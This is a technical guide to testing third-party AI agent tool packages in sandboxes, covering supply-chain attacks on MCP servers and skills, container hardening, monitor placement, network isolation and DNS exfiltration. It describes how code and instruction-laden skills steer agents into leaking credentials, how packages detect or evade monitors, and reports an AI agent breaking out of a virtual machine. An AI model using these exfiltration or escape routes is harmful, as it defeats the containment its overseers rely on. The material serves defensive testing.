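# Testing untrusted AI tool packages in a sandbox: network isolation, filesystem comparison and what they miss

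## What an AI agent installs and why it is test-run first

Sandbox testing of AI tool packages means running third-party code in a sandbox, a restricted and monitored environment, before an AI agent uses that code on a real machine. The code gives the agent's language model new abilities, such as reading files, querying a database or sending email. In a typical test, an examiner puts the code in a container (which isolates it from the rest of the computer), gives it no network connection, calls its tools one at a time, and compares the files before and after each call.

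### Packages, servers and skills

A package is a bundle of code that a developer publishes under a name and version number so that other people can download it with one command. Most JavaScript packages are published in a public registry called npm, and most Python packages in one called PyPI. Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, for jobs such as parsing dates or connecting to a database. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a user who installs one package may receive code written by dozens of people. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 78,302 projects that looked like tool servers for AI agents and found 662,693 declared dependencies among them, an average of more than eight per project, not counting the dependencies of those dependencies.

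Some packages also carry an install script, a command that the package manager (the program that downloads packages) can run automatically during installation. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but they also let a dishonest author run code before the user has tried the package.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common message format for connecting AI applications with outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI agent through this protocol. Despite the name, many of these servers run on the user's own laptop. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates three roles: the host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor; the server is the program with the tools; and a client, inside the host, manages the connection to one server.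 A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool, with its arguments and the response. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026, eleven months after the earliest entry.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads and follows. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), it is usually a text file named SKILL.md and perhaps a few Python or JavaScript helpers. A skill has no running program of its own. As Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cloak and Detonate*, the agent treats the text as instructions and runs the scripts with the agent's own privileges, so the harmful part of a skill can be an ordinary English sentence.

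### From a registry entry to a running process

The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers uses the example of the Filesystem Server, which lets Claude Desktop read, create and move files. To install it, the user adds a short entry to a configuration file and then restarts Claude Desktop. The entry contains the command `npx`, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step; the flag `-y`, which confirms the installation in advance; the name of the package; and the paths of two folders, Desktop and Downloads.

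The remaining steps run without further prompts. The host reads the file and executes the command. `npx` fetches the package and its dependencies, and an install script can run at this point. The entry in the guide gives no version number, so a first download gets whichever release the publisher has marked as the latest. The client then starts the server as a subprocess (a program launched by another program), normally under the same user account. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the two exchange text messages over the subprocess's standard input and output, one per line.

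The client next requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and argument format. (Older versions of the protocol began with a handshake. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed it, and every request now carries its own protocol version.) The host passes the descriptions to the model, the model selects a tool, and the user sees a prompt asking for approval before the first tool call goes out. By then, any install script has finished and the server's code has been running since start-up, both because of one entry in a configuration file.

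### What the process inherits, and what approval covers

The guide warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and can therefore do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The two folder paths in the entry do not change this, because they are arguments to the server. The server's own code has to check each request against them, and the operating system does not enforce them. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a past flaw in this check that let requests reach folders outside the permitted ones.

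Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The Model Context Protocol debugging guide specifies that local MCP servers inherit only a limited subset of these variables, which differs by platform, and that the user must add any others to the configuration file. A server that needs a key for a search service therefore gets it from that file, where the key is stored as plain text and any other program under the same account can ordinarily read it. Many developers also keep secrets in files named `.env`, which the limit does not cover. A plugin that loads inside the agent's own process, rather than running as a separate server, can access whatever that process can.

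Unless somebody restricts it, the process can also connect to any address that the user's machine can reach, including office systems that are closed to the outside world. Kraishan describes code behind a registry name as running with the user's "credentials, network position, and file system".

The approval prompt controls only the messages that the agent sends to a tool. It shows the user which tool the agent wants to call and with what arguments, and a refusal stops that message from being sent. It does not restrict what the process does after receiving an approved message, or between messages. Huang and colleagues point out that in typical local set-ups the client's prompt places no limit on the paths that the server process may open. A user can approve a harmless-looking request about a code repository, and the process can open a private key elsewhere on the disk while handling it.

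The Model Context Protocol's official security guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get their consent. It only recommends that the client run the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. Even a careful user has no way of knowing what the command will do, so someone who can examine the package needs to do so before it is installed.

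### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker might do and what the defender assumes. For tool packages, it has to cover code that is malicious from the start, code that becomes malicious in an update, and legitimate code that an attacker can manipulate through its input.

Packages that were malicious from the start include fake MCP servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. In the ClawHavoc campaign, described by Ji and colleagues, attackers planted more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace. Installing one such package is enough to put a user at risk, and how common they are depends heavily on where and when they are counted. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious cases among 98,380 public skills. It also cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub, which was roughly a fifth of everything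 there.

Updates are harder to guard against, because the user has already decided to trust the name. The email server postmark-mcp went bad in this way, and two compromises in the autumn of 2026 followed the same course with packages from legitimate publishers:

- **MemTensor, September 2026.** Attackers obtained publishing tokens from the release pipelines of MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents, and released poisoned packages on both npm and PyPI. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the npm plugin launched a credential stealer when the agent's gateway started and at every memory recall, passing it the host process's environment and, during recall, the user's prompt; the Python package launched it on import.
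- **Tensorlake, October 2026.** Version 0.5.144 of the `tensorlake` development kit on npm carried an install script that started a self-spreading credential stealer, as described in The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). Its targets included the MCP configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other AI applications, and it could republish infected versions of the victim's own packages.

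Tensorlake's malware ran during installation, while MemTensor's ran at start-up, on import or during ordinary use. A tester who monitored only the installation would have missed MemTensor's malware, and one who started monitoring at the first tool call would have been too late to see Tensorlake's run. In MemTensor's npm plugin, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious but 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so testing one version would not have shown whether the next was safe.

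Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had more than one, and found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised while every identifier stayed the same. These silent changes include rewritten descriptions, which are by far the most common kind, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host are more concerning. Kraishan does not call them malicious and supposes that most were routine migrations, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so what a tool does can change without any change to its registry entry.

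An honest tool that an attacker can steer is the easiest case to overlook. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents, and an attacker who controls some of that text can influence the arguments the agent sends to a tool. If the tool checks its arguments badly, it can open a file it should not and return the contents, even though its developer meant no harm. Huang and colleagues searched for this flaw by planting credential files outside the area where each tool is meant to work, then calling the tool with hostile arguments. They confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, and their disclosures led to 13 security advisories, with two entries in the public vulnerability catalogue for Anthropic's Git server. Because the team tested candidates picked out by an earlier screening, the count does not give a rate for the whole ecosystem. The results do show that a publisher's good reputation is poor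 evidence of safety here, and that a tester who sends only ordinary inputs will not find the flaw.

Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker can study all of the examiner's rules and put anything into the package, but cannot tamper with the machine used for the examination. This assumption suits testing generally. Remote MCP servers fall outside the method because their code runs on someone else's computer, where a tester can send requests and read responses but cannot watch the files.

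### Reading the code and running it

An examiner can read code or text without running it, which is called static analysis, or run the code and observe its behaviour, which is called dynamic analysis. Static analysis is safe, takes few resources, and reaches parts of a program that a test run might never trigger. Kraishan's census, for example, applied 31 search patterns to the source code of 14,353 servers without starting any of them.

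Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. The scanner did very well on faults that are visible in the text, such as dependencies with no fixed version, where 39 of 42 findings were real. Only 7 of 42 were real for command injection, in which outside input ends up as a command that the computer executes. Whether text reaches the command line depends on what the program does with it later, and pattern matching cannot trace that.

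Scanners also miss problems. Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real issues in only two, but most of those files' authors presumably had nothing to hide. Malicious authors can disguise their code, and Ji and colleagues found that disguised versions of known malicious skills passed most of the scanners they tested. Scanning a package also can't find code that isn't in it, such as a second-stage payload, which is malicious code that the program downloads after installation. Tensorlake's malware could execute code supplied remotely.

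Ordinary software also has databases of known vulnerabilities, and a scanner can check a project's dependencies against them before anything runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) finds that MCP has neither a standard configuration file to scan nor a vulnerability database for MCP servers. Scanning is still useful, but a clean scan is a weak reason to give a tool access to one's files.

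### The reasoning behind a test run

To steal data, a program must read it and get a copy to someone outside. The second step is called exfiltration, and it usually happens through egress, the network traffic that leaves the machine. Disguising the code can change how it looks, but the program must still take both steps, and a tester who controls the whole environment can interfere with each.

The tester therefore cuts off the network, so that any theft that depends on it fails during the test and attempted connections can be recorded. The tester also plants canaries, which are fake secrets that can be recognised immediately wherever they later appear. The Tensorlake malware is a fair guide to where to put them, since it targeted SSH keys (which open remote machines), cloud credentials and `.env` files. Whether reading a key is suspicious depends on what the tool is for. A currency converter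 has no obvious reason to open an SSH key, but a file-search tool might do so in the course of legitimate work.

The tester then looks for traces by comparing two snapshots of the filesystem. A snapshot records every file's path, type, permissions and content hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) at one moment, and a filesystem diff lists the files added, changed or deleted between two snapshots. The Tensorlake malware put settings files into code repositories so that it would run again when a developer opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. A diff would list those files, provided the sandbox held a repository for the malware to write to. But a diff can miss an attempt to steal a key, because a program can read the key, hold it in memory and try to send it without changing the contents of any file. To see that, the tester needs a system call trace, a log of the requests a program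 makes to the operating system kernel, such as open, read and connect.

A tool with no network access can still leak data, such as a stolen key, in the response it returns to the caller. The sandbox has to allow this response, because without it there is nothing to test. The file disclosures that Huang and colleagues measured were in the tool's ordinary output, so cutting the network would not have stopped them. The tester therefore also has to search every response for the canaries.

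## Separating the code from the host machine

A suspected credential stealer could take the tester's own credentials, so the code must not be able to reach the machine that hosts the test. On Linux the usual barrier is a container, which is an ordinary process, or group of processes, that the kernel places under several separate restrictions. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and every file. Docker, the best-known container software, applies a default set of these restrictions when someone types `docker run`.

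### What a container consists of

Namespaces determine what a process can see. Each one gives the processes inside it their own version of something the whole machine normally shares. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A mount namespace gives a process its own tree of files. A PID namespace gives it its own list of processes, so it cannot see or stop those outside, and a network namespace gives it its own network devices, or none. In a user namespace, root, the administrator account, can map to an account without special privileges on the host. Docker supports user namespaces but does not turn them on by default. The other types cover the hostname, message queues, the control-group directory and the clocks that count from start-up. No namespace covers the calendar date, so a tester needs another way to trigger malware that waits for a particular day.

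Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, and how many processes it can run. This stops one container from exhausting the machine, but does not restrict its access to other people's data.

Capabilities split root's power into separate permissions, such as loading a kernel module or mounting a filesystem. Docker grants containers only a short allowlist of these, so even a process that becomes root inside a container normally cannot do either.

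A seccomp filter makes the kernel check each system call and reject any that the filter does not permit. Docker's default profile blocks around 44 calls, including the io_uring family, whose flaws attackers can use to break out of containers. The profile gives up some protection for compatibility, and Docker rates it only "moderately protective". *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that the profile still allowed 361 calls unconditionally in May 2026.

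The container's files come from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers, such as a basic Linux system, then Node.js, then the test tools. Docker adds an empty writable layer on top. When a process changes a file from a lower layer, the change goes into a copy in the top layer. The image stays the same, so every test can start from the same state, and the top layer also records the changes. Writing to this layer is slower. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) reports write speeds of 11 to 15% of those on an ordinary volume, although file metadata operations ran 1.3 to 4.8 times faster. Installing an npm package mostly means creating many small files, so it probably slows down less than the write speeds suggest.

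A small program called runc assembles all this. It creates the namespaces, applies the limits, mounts the layers and then starts the package's code.

### A minimal hardened configuration

Docker's defaults have to suit almost any application, but a test of possibly hostile code can use much stricter settings. Most of the settings below also appear in the *OWASP Docker Security Cheat Sheet*, a widely used list of good practice.

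| Setting | In Docker | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-root user | `--user 10001` | Changing system files, and attacks that start from root inside the container |
| No capabilities | `--cap-drop=ALL` | Using any remaining piece of root's power |
| No new privileges | `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | Becoming root by launching a program that carries root's rights |
| Read-only image, one writable area | `--read-only --tmpfs /home/tester` | Altering the system or the test tools |
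| Memory limit | `--memory=1g` | Exhausting the host's memory |
| Process limit | `--pids-limit=256` | Starting processes until the host stalls |
| Time limit | A timer outside the container that stops it | Running for ever |
| No host folders | No `--volume` or `--mount` that points at the host | Reading or changing the tester's own files |
| No daemon socket | Never share `/var/run/docker.sock` | Starting a new container that has none of these limits |

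The no-new-privileges flag concerns setuid programs, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. Most Linux images contain a few that belong to root, and Akamai's *An Overview of Docker Security Essentials* recommends the flag because it stops processes from using these programs to gain root's rights.

The writable area should hold the test user's home folder with a sample project in it, so that malware like Tensorlake's has a repository to write to. The `--tmpfs` option keeps that area in memory, and Docker discards it when the container stops, so the tester has to take the last snapshot before then.

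The Docker daemon, a background service, normally runs as root, and anyone who can send it commands can start a container with the host's whole disk mounted inside. Programs reach the daemon through a socket, a special file for exchanging messages. According to Quarkslab's *Why is exposing the docker socket a really bad idea*, access to that file amounts to root access to the host. Granting that access would make the rest of the table pointless. A local MCP server can communicate with the tester without the socket, using only standard input and output.

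Docker's `--privileged` option removes much of this protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found it hard-coded in Daytona, a sandbox product for AI agents. The option turned off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor (a Linux access-control system), and an operator could restore them only by changing Daytona's code.

### The shared kernel

Even a strictly configured container makes its system calls to the host's kernel. If a permitted call has a flaw, code in the container may be able to exploit it and take over the host, which is called a container escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 in the five isolation engines they studied. An attacker needs only one kernel flaw that is reachable from the container, although many are in hardware drivers and other code that a container cannot reach.

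One such flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), became public on 29 April 2026. It is a privilege escalation flaw, which lets a program with an ordinary account become root. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) traces it to the kernel's encryption interface in versions released since 2017 and lists Linux-based containers among the affected systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned that a working exploit was circulating and that no Linux distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Updating the kernel fixes the flaw. Docker has also changed its default seccomp profile to block the type of socket that leads to it, but this only helps testers who keep the default profile, not those who run containers with `--privileged`.

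Flaws in runc can also allow escapes. Its maintainers published three advisories on 5 November 2025, all about how runc handles mounts and kernel control files while setting up a container. To hide sensitive kernel files from a container, runc masks their paths by mounting something harmless over them. In CVE-2025-31133, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-9493-H29P-RFM2* (2025), a race condition (a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations) could defeat the mask. CVE-2025-52881, in OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), let an attacker redirect runc's writes to kernel control files and has a severity of 7.3 out of 10. AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 as fixing all three flaws.

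A milder case followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, reported that a malicious image could make runc change the host's files in limited ways, rated its severity 3.3, and listed the fixed versions as 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3. Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* explains that Docker is not exploitable because it covers the top level of the image with a read-only layer, whereas Podman and containerd, two other container systems, do not. The attack needs a malicious image, so testers using Podman or containerd should also be protected if they start from a trusted image and install the package without root rights.

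### gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

Updates fix known flaws. A tester who also worries about unknown ones can put another layer between the package and the host's kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts the container's system calls and carries out most of them itself. Each container has its own Sentry, as *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains, and a helper called the Gofer handles access to files. Code that wants to reach the host through system calls generally has to get past the Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a filter limits the Sentry to 84 host system calls.

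gVisor mainly slows file access and network connections. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in healthcare, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. Only the file figure matters in a test without a network. Compatibility is a bigger concern, since gVisor does not implement every system call and, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), runs fewer programs than Docker does. *Sandlock* (2026) singles out build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. A package that compiles a component during installation may therefore fail under gVisor even if it is not malicious.

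A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and leaves little code to attack. It has its own Linux kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host. The guest kernel handles the tested code's system calls, and the host is involved only when the guest uses one of the devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes Firecracker, one such system, as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a conventional virtual machine but not out of Firecracker, although it did freeze the host.

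A microVM's guest kernel is real Linux, so most Linux software should run in it, but the products built around microVMs vary. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five sandboxes for coding agents; two passed 19 and the other three passed 12. The tests measured convenience for developers on a Mac, so they are only a loose guide to how many packages would run. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* has more direct evidence about MCP servers. Anthropic first ran users' local servers inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine but later moved them out, partly because updates to the machine broke the servers' dependencies and partly because some servers had to connect to a database or other process on the host. To test a server that needs a database on the host, a tester has to put a stand-in database inside the sandbox.

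Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the engines on one physical server. In the table below, the light job printed a line of text, and the heavy job loaded two Python data libraries.

| | Container (runc) | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the tested code's system calls | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| Different host system calls seen, light and heavy job | 57 and 62 | 33 and 41 | 13 and 13 |
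| Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Published escape-class flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The container column is based on Daytona with its privileged setting, so a hardened container might do somewhat better. The last row is the weakest evidence, because a count of published flaws depends on how hard people have looked. The microVM engine libkrun had no published flaws, but it also had no public programme of automated bug-hunting, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it. Neither of Firecracker's two flaws came with a demonstrated takeover of the host. Copy Fail is a more concrete comparison. It affects an ordinary container directly and a microVM only through the guest's kernel, and according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov it largely does not apply to gVisor.

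Another way to avoid the problem is to run the tool as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose programs cannot make system calls. They can use only the functions that the runtime (the program that executes them) supplies. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of these functions for things like files, clocks and environment variables. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can run MCP tools under WASI, with access to one data folder and a few chosen environment variables. The tester does not have to think of everything to block, because the tool has no access by default.

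The drawback is that most MCP servers are JavaScript or Python packages written for a normal operating system, so someone has to compile or adapt each one. Of the 30 programs in Tan and colleagues' controlled trial, 15 ran only natively. For real repositories, the team relied mainly on native runs, which it recommends putting inside a sandbox such as Docker. An adapted tool also differs slightly from the program users install, so a clean result for one may not apply to the other.

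Speed should rarely decide the choice of sandbox. *Sandlock* argues that setting up a container or microVM is out of proportion to a 50-millisecond Python call, which is fair for an agent that makes such calls all day. Package tests take longer. Tan and colleagues' successful scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 24 seconds, mostly because of building and starting the server. By comparison, *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) measured an average container start of 550 milliseconds. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* found that Docker Desktop, which runs containers inside a virtual machine on Mac and Windows, took 2.69 times as long as native Linux to start one. Even that delay is tolerable once per package. For unknown packages from npm or PyPI, a microVM is a sensible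 default where the hardware supports it, and gVisor is a good substitute elsewhere.

Whichever engine the tester picks, the code around it may be weaker. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) have been dependable across its products, while a network proxy it wrote itself let data out. The scripts that send messages to a tested package and collect its files deserve the same suspicion.

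### Where the observer sits

A boundary that isolates the package can also hide its behavior from the tester, so where the monitor runs matters as much as its features.

A monitor is easiest to run inside the container with the package, but it is least trustworthy there. The two share a process list and often a user account, so hostile code can detect the monitor, stop it or edit its log. Giving the monitor its own account and sending the log elsewhere makes tampering harder, but the package may still detect the monitor and avoid doing anything harmful while it is running.

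A monitor in the host's kernel avoids most of this. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, run each MCP server in Docker, send it hostile arguments, and record its system calls, file access and connections with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel. The server has no monitoring process to find or kill, although code that takes over the kernel could disable the monitor. This method flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers in the trial, whereas the team's static scanner flagged two because it could not read JavaScript. However, five servers with different flaws received the same risk score of 60.7, and the trial included no harmless servers, so it did not measure the false-positive rate.

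Their system also requires privileged containers. Docker's default restrictions stop a container from loading eBPF programs, and the usual way around them is the `--privileged` option, which removes most of the container's protection. This is acceptable if the privileged container holds only the monitor, but a tested package running in the same container could use those privileges to escape.

gVisor can monitor a package as well as isolate it, because the Sentry already processes the package's system calls and can log them without adding anything to the container. The package can recognise gVisor from the kernel version that programs see, which includes gVisor's name, but it cannot edit the log unless it breaks the Sentry. Package Analysis, an open-source project that test-runs new releases from public registries, logs system calls this way and also captures network packets. It runs the gVisor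 container inside an outer container that needs `--privileged`. Code that escaped from gVisor would therefore face few further restrictions, which is a good reason to run both containers on a disposable virtual machine.

MicroVMs are the hardest to monitor. The guest kernel handles the package's system calls, so they never appear on the host, where a monitor can detect only the virtual machine's own process. Corporate security teams had this problem with Claude Cowork, because their software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy was to provide event logs that administrators can fetch afterwards. These don't allow live monitoring, but that may not matter to a tester who reads the results after the run. A tester can also put the monitor in the guest's kernel, where it is safe until the package becomes root there, or compare the virtual disk from the host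 before and after the run, which the package cannot interfere with. Virtual machine introspection goes further and inspects the guest's memory from outside. In the 2025 study of that technique, preparing to watch 100 to 500 files added only 0.5 to 1.3% to a container's start-up time.

None of these positions prevents theft. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Pack-A-Mal*, extended Package Analysis and tested it on a malicious version of a Solana cryptocurrency library, to which they had added code that steals SSH keys. The sandbox recorded the commands, system calls and connections as intended, but it had a working network connection, and the team's demonstration shows the key reaching the attacker's server.

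## Cutting off the network

The SSH key in that demonstration reached the attacker because the sandbox had a working internet connection. The simplest remedy is to run the package without one, using Docker's `--network none` option. This stops ordinary uploads, but the tester also loses some evidence, because they can't see what data the program would have sent.

### A container with only a loopback device

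The option relies on the network namespace. According to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, each namespace has its own network devices, firewall rules, port numbers and routing tables, which tell the kernel where to send traffic. A physical network card can belong to only one namespace at a time, so a new namespace has no link to the outside until somebody creates one. The usual link is a veth pair, two connected virtual devices with one in the container and the other on the host.

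With `--network none`, Docker does not create that pair. Docker's *None network driver* shows that only a loopback device remains, with the address 127.0.0.1, which carries traffic only between programs inside the container. A package can still start a web server and connect to it. The kernel has no route to any outside address, so it rejects requests to those addresses before producing a packet.

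Data can also leave through the tool's response to the caller and through any socket file that the tester has shared with the container. Such a socket still works because the network namespace isolates only sockets that have no file. The Docker daemon's socket is the most dangerous one to share.

### Following one failed upload

Suppose a package has read an SSH key and tries to send it over HTTPS to a server called `collector.example`.

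A program that connects to a server by name first has to turn the name into a numeric address. The C library reads the address of a name server from `/etc/resolv.conf` and tries to contact that server. If the server is outside the container, the kernel reports that the network is unreachable, and glibc, the C library in most Linux distributions, gives up before sending the query. A system call trace then shows an attempt to reach a name server, but not the name the program was looking up. To learn that name, a tester can change the address in the file to 127.0.0.1. The kernel then accepts the query, and a trace that saves message contents will include the name even though no program is listening at that address.

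After a failed lookup, the program has no address, so it normally never tries to connect to the collector. If the author wrote a numeric address into the code, the program skips the lookup and calls connect directly. The trace records the address, the port and the error the kernel returns.

The program receives an error either way. In Node.js, for example, the error message for a failed lookup includes the hostname. A legitimate package may print that message to standard error, which the Model Context Protocol lets servers use for logging, so a tester should save that stream. A credential stealer will probably catch the error and print nothing.

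After a connection fails, the program may try again, exit, return an error to the agent or continue normally. Repeated attempts add entries to the trace, and their timing can be informative, but a program that doesn't retry adds no more. Many legitimate packages also contact a server when they start, to check for updates or report usage, so a failed connection is weak evidence of theft.

The key doesn't appear in any of these network records because an HTTPS client sends data only after it has opened a connection and set up encryption, and this attempt failed before either step. A refused connection can therefore reveal the destination at most. Without a system call trace, the tester may not get even that, since Docker doesn't log failed connections from a no-network container and a packet capture on the host has no packets to record. A blocked theft can then look the same as a package that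 never tried to send the key.

### Reaching a server that listens on a port

A local MCP server that uses standard input and output works normally without a network, because its messages travel through pipes rather than network devices. With Docker, the tester only has to add the `-i` option, which keeps standard input open.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol keeps the protocol's other standard transport, Streamable HTTP. A server of this type runs as an independent process and waits for requests at a web address. In a container with no network, it starts and opens its port without an error, but the host can't reach the port because it is in the container's own network namespace and no network device connects the two. Leovilhena ran into this problem in *sandbox-mcp*, an open-source project for running an agent's code safely, and calls `--network=none` "the obvious choice"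 that does not work.

Many servers support both transports, and the easiest solution for those is to use standard input and output. Otherwise, the tester can put the test client inside the server's network namespace. Docker can start a second container that shares the first one's namespace, and a client there can reach the server at 127.0.0.1 and pass messages to the tester through its own standard input and output. The namespace still has no route out. This method also works for servers that accept connections only on 127.0.0.1, as the protocol recommends for local use. OpenSandbox uses a similar arrangement for its network filter, which runs in a helper container next to the sandboxed application.

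Leovilhena chose an internal network, which lets the host connect to the container but gives the container no route to the internet. This is convenient because ordinary port publishing still works. However, OSV's *Moby's external DNS requests from 'internal' networks could lead to data exfiltration* (2024) explains that containers on such a network can still reach the host's gateway address and any host service listening there, such as a developer's database. Name lookups may also leave the network. For code that might be hostile, a client in a shared namespace is the better choice.

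### Five ways to set up the network

A tester who wants to see more than a refusal has to let the package communicate with something.

| Setting | What the tester can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No network | How the package behaves offline, and some destinations if a system call trace is running | The package gives up early, so its later steps never run |
| Refused but logged connections | Host, port, time and number of attempts | The package still gives up early, and a flaw in the logging proxy or resolver could let data out |
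| Simulated services | The whole request, including stolen data, if the package accepts the false answers | The package may recognise the simulation or need a real reply |
| Allowlisting proxy | How the package works with a real service, and which other hosts it tries | Data can leave through a permitted host |
| Open but recorded traffic | Which real servers the package contacts, and what it downloads if the tester can decrypt the traffic | Real theft, and attacks on other people's machines |

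A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, and it can record each request before refusing it. Docker's *Network policies*, a guide to its sandboxes for AI agents, includes a sample log showing three blocked requests to port 443 of a company server and one to port 22 of a machine on a private network. Each entry gives the host, the rule that applied, the time of the latest attempt and the number of attempts. A currency converter has no reason to try port 22, which SSH uses, so an entry like the second would justify a closer look. But the log would be identical whether the package was trying to send a private key or check a version number.

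Network controls may also not cover every program. Some proxies rely on environment variables to direct programs to them, and a program that ignores those variables leaves no entry in the proxy's log. OpenSandbox instead intercepts name lookups without the application's cooperation. When the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks a host, the result of the sandboxed command names that host. However, this sandbox covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers run outside it, so a tester who wants to confine them has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

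**Simulated services.** A simulator answers every DNS lookup with its own address, accepts the connection and returns a plausible reply. INetSim and FakeNet-NG, two free tools from malware analysis, do this for web, mail and other common services. If the package accepts the reply, it sends its upload, which the simulator saves. The tester can then search the upload for canaries without any data leaving the sandbox. The simulator can run inside a namespace with no outside route, so a mistake in the simulator's code will not cause a leak.

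Simulating the network takes more work than refusing connections. Connections made directly to IP addresses skip the DNS lookup, so the tester needs a firewall rule to redirect them. HTTPS clients also check the server's certificate and will reject the simulator's unless the tester has made the package trust it. Some programs continue only after they receive a particular response. A package that requests a second-stage payload from its author's server will get a generic page instead, and the test may end there.

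If the sandbox leaves network traffic open but records it, the package gets real answers. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a sample deployment that combines flow logs, which record connections by numeric address, with logs of name lookups. Neither log contains the data sent. A full packet capture does, though mostly in encrypted form. Open traffic also lets theft succeed, as it did in the Solana demonstration, and the attacker may learn that somebody is examining the package. This setting makes sense mainly when a package already looks malicious and someone needs to see what it downloads. The tester should use a disposable machine that holds only fake secrets, and should block private network addresses and the address from which cloud machines get their credentials.

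A tester can run most packages first with no network and a system call trace, then again with simulated services if the trace shows an attempt to connect. A package built around one web service may do almost nothing in either setup, so it needs an allowlist.

### How name lookups get out

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `github.com` into numeric addresses. Researchers keep finding that DNS still works in sandboxes that their makers describe as isolated.

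A program usually sends a DNS lookup to a nearby resolver, which passes it on until it reaches the name server for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can see the names that people look up. If malware looks up a name that has stolen text in front of the attacker's domain, the text reaches the attacker, even if the malware can't open any connections. One lookup carries little data, but an access key is short enough to fit.

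#### Docker's internal networks

A leak of this kind in Docker, CVE-2024-29018, became public in March 2024. OSV's advisory traces it to a workaround in Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. An internal network has no default route, and firewall rules drop its outgoing traffic. The Docker daemon acts as a resolver for containers and forwards queries for names it does not recognise to an outside name server. It normally sends these queries from the container's own namespace, so on an internal network they do not reach that server, as intended.

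Many Linux hosts, however, run their own DNS resolver on a loopback address. A container has a separate loopback device, so requests from its namespace cannot reach the host's resolver. To keep lookups working, the daemon sent these requests from the host's namespace when it detected this setup. The internal network's restrictions do not apply there, so a container with no other internet access could still send DNS lookups to the internet.

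Docker versions 23.0.11, 25.0.5 and 26.0.0-rc3 stop forwarding DNS lookups from internal networks. On older versions, testers can set a custom name server with the `--dns` option, which forces lookups to go through the container's own network namespace. Docker Desktop did not have the flaw. The advisory gives it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The developers proposed the fix in public because they did not at first see a security problem. They issued an advisory because Docker's documentation had said that an internal network would "completely isolate" containers from outside communication.

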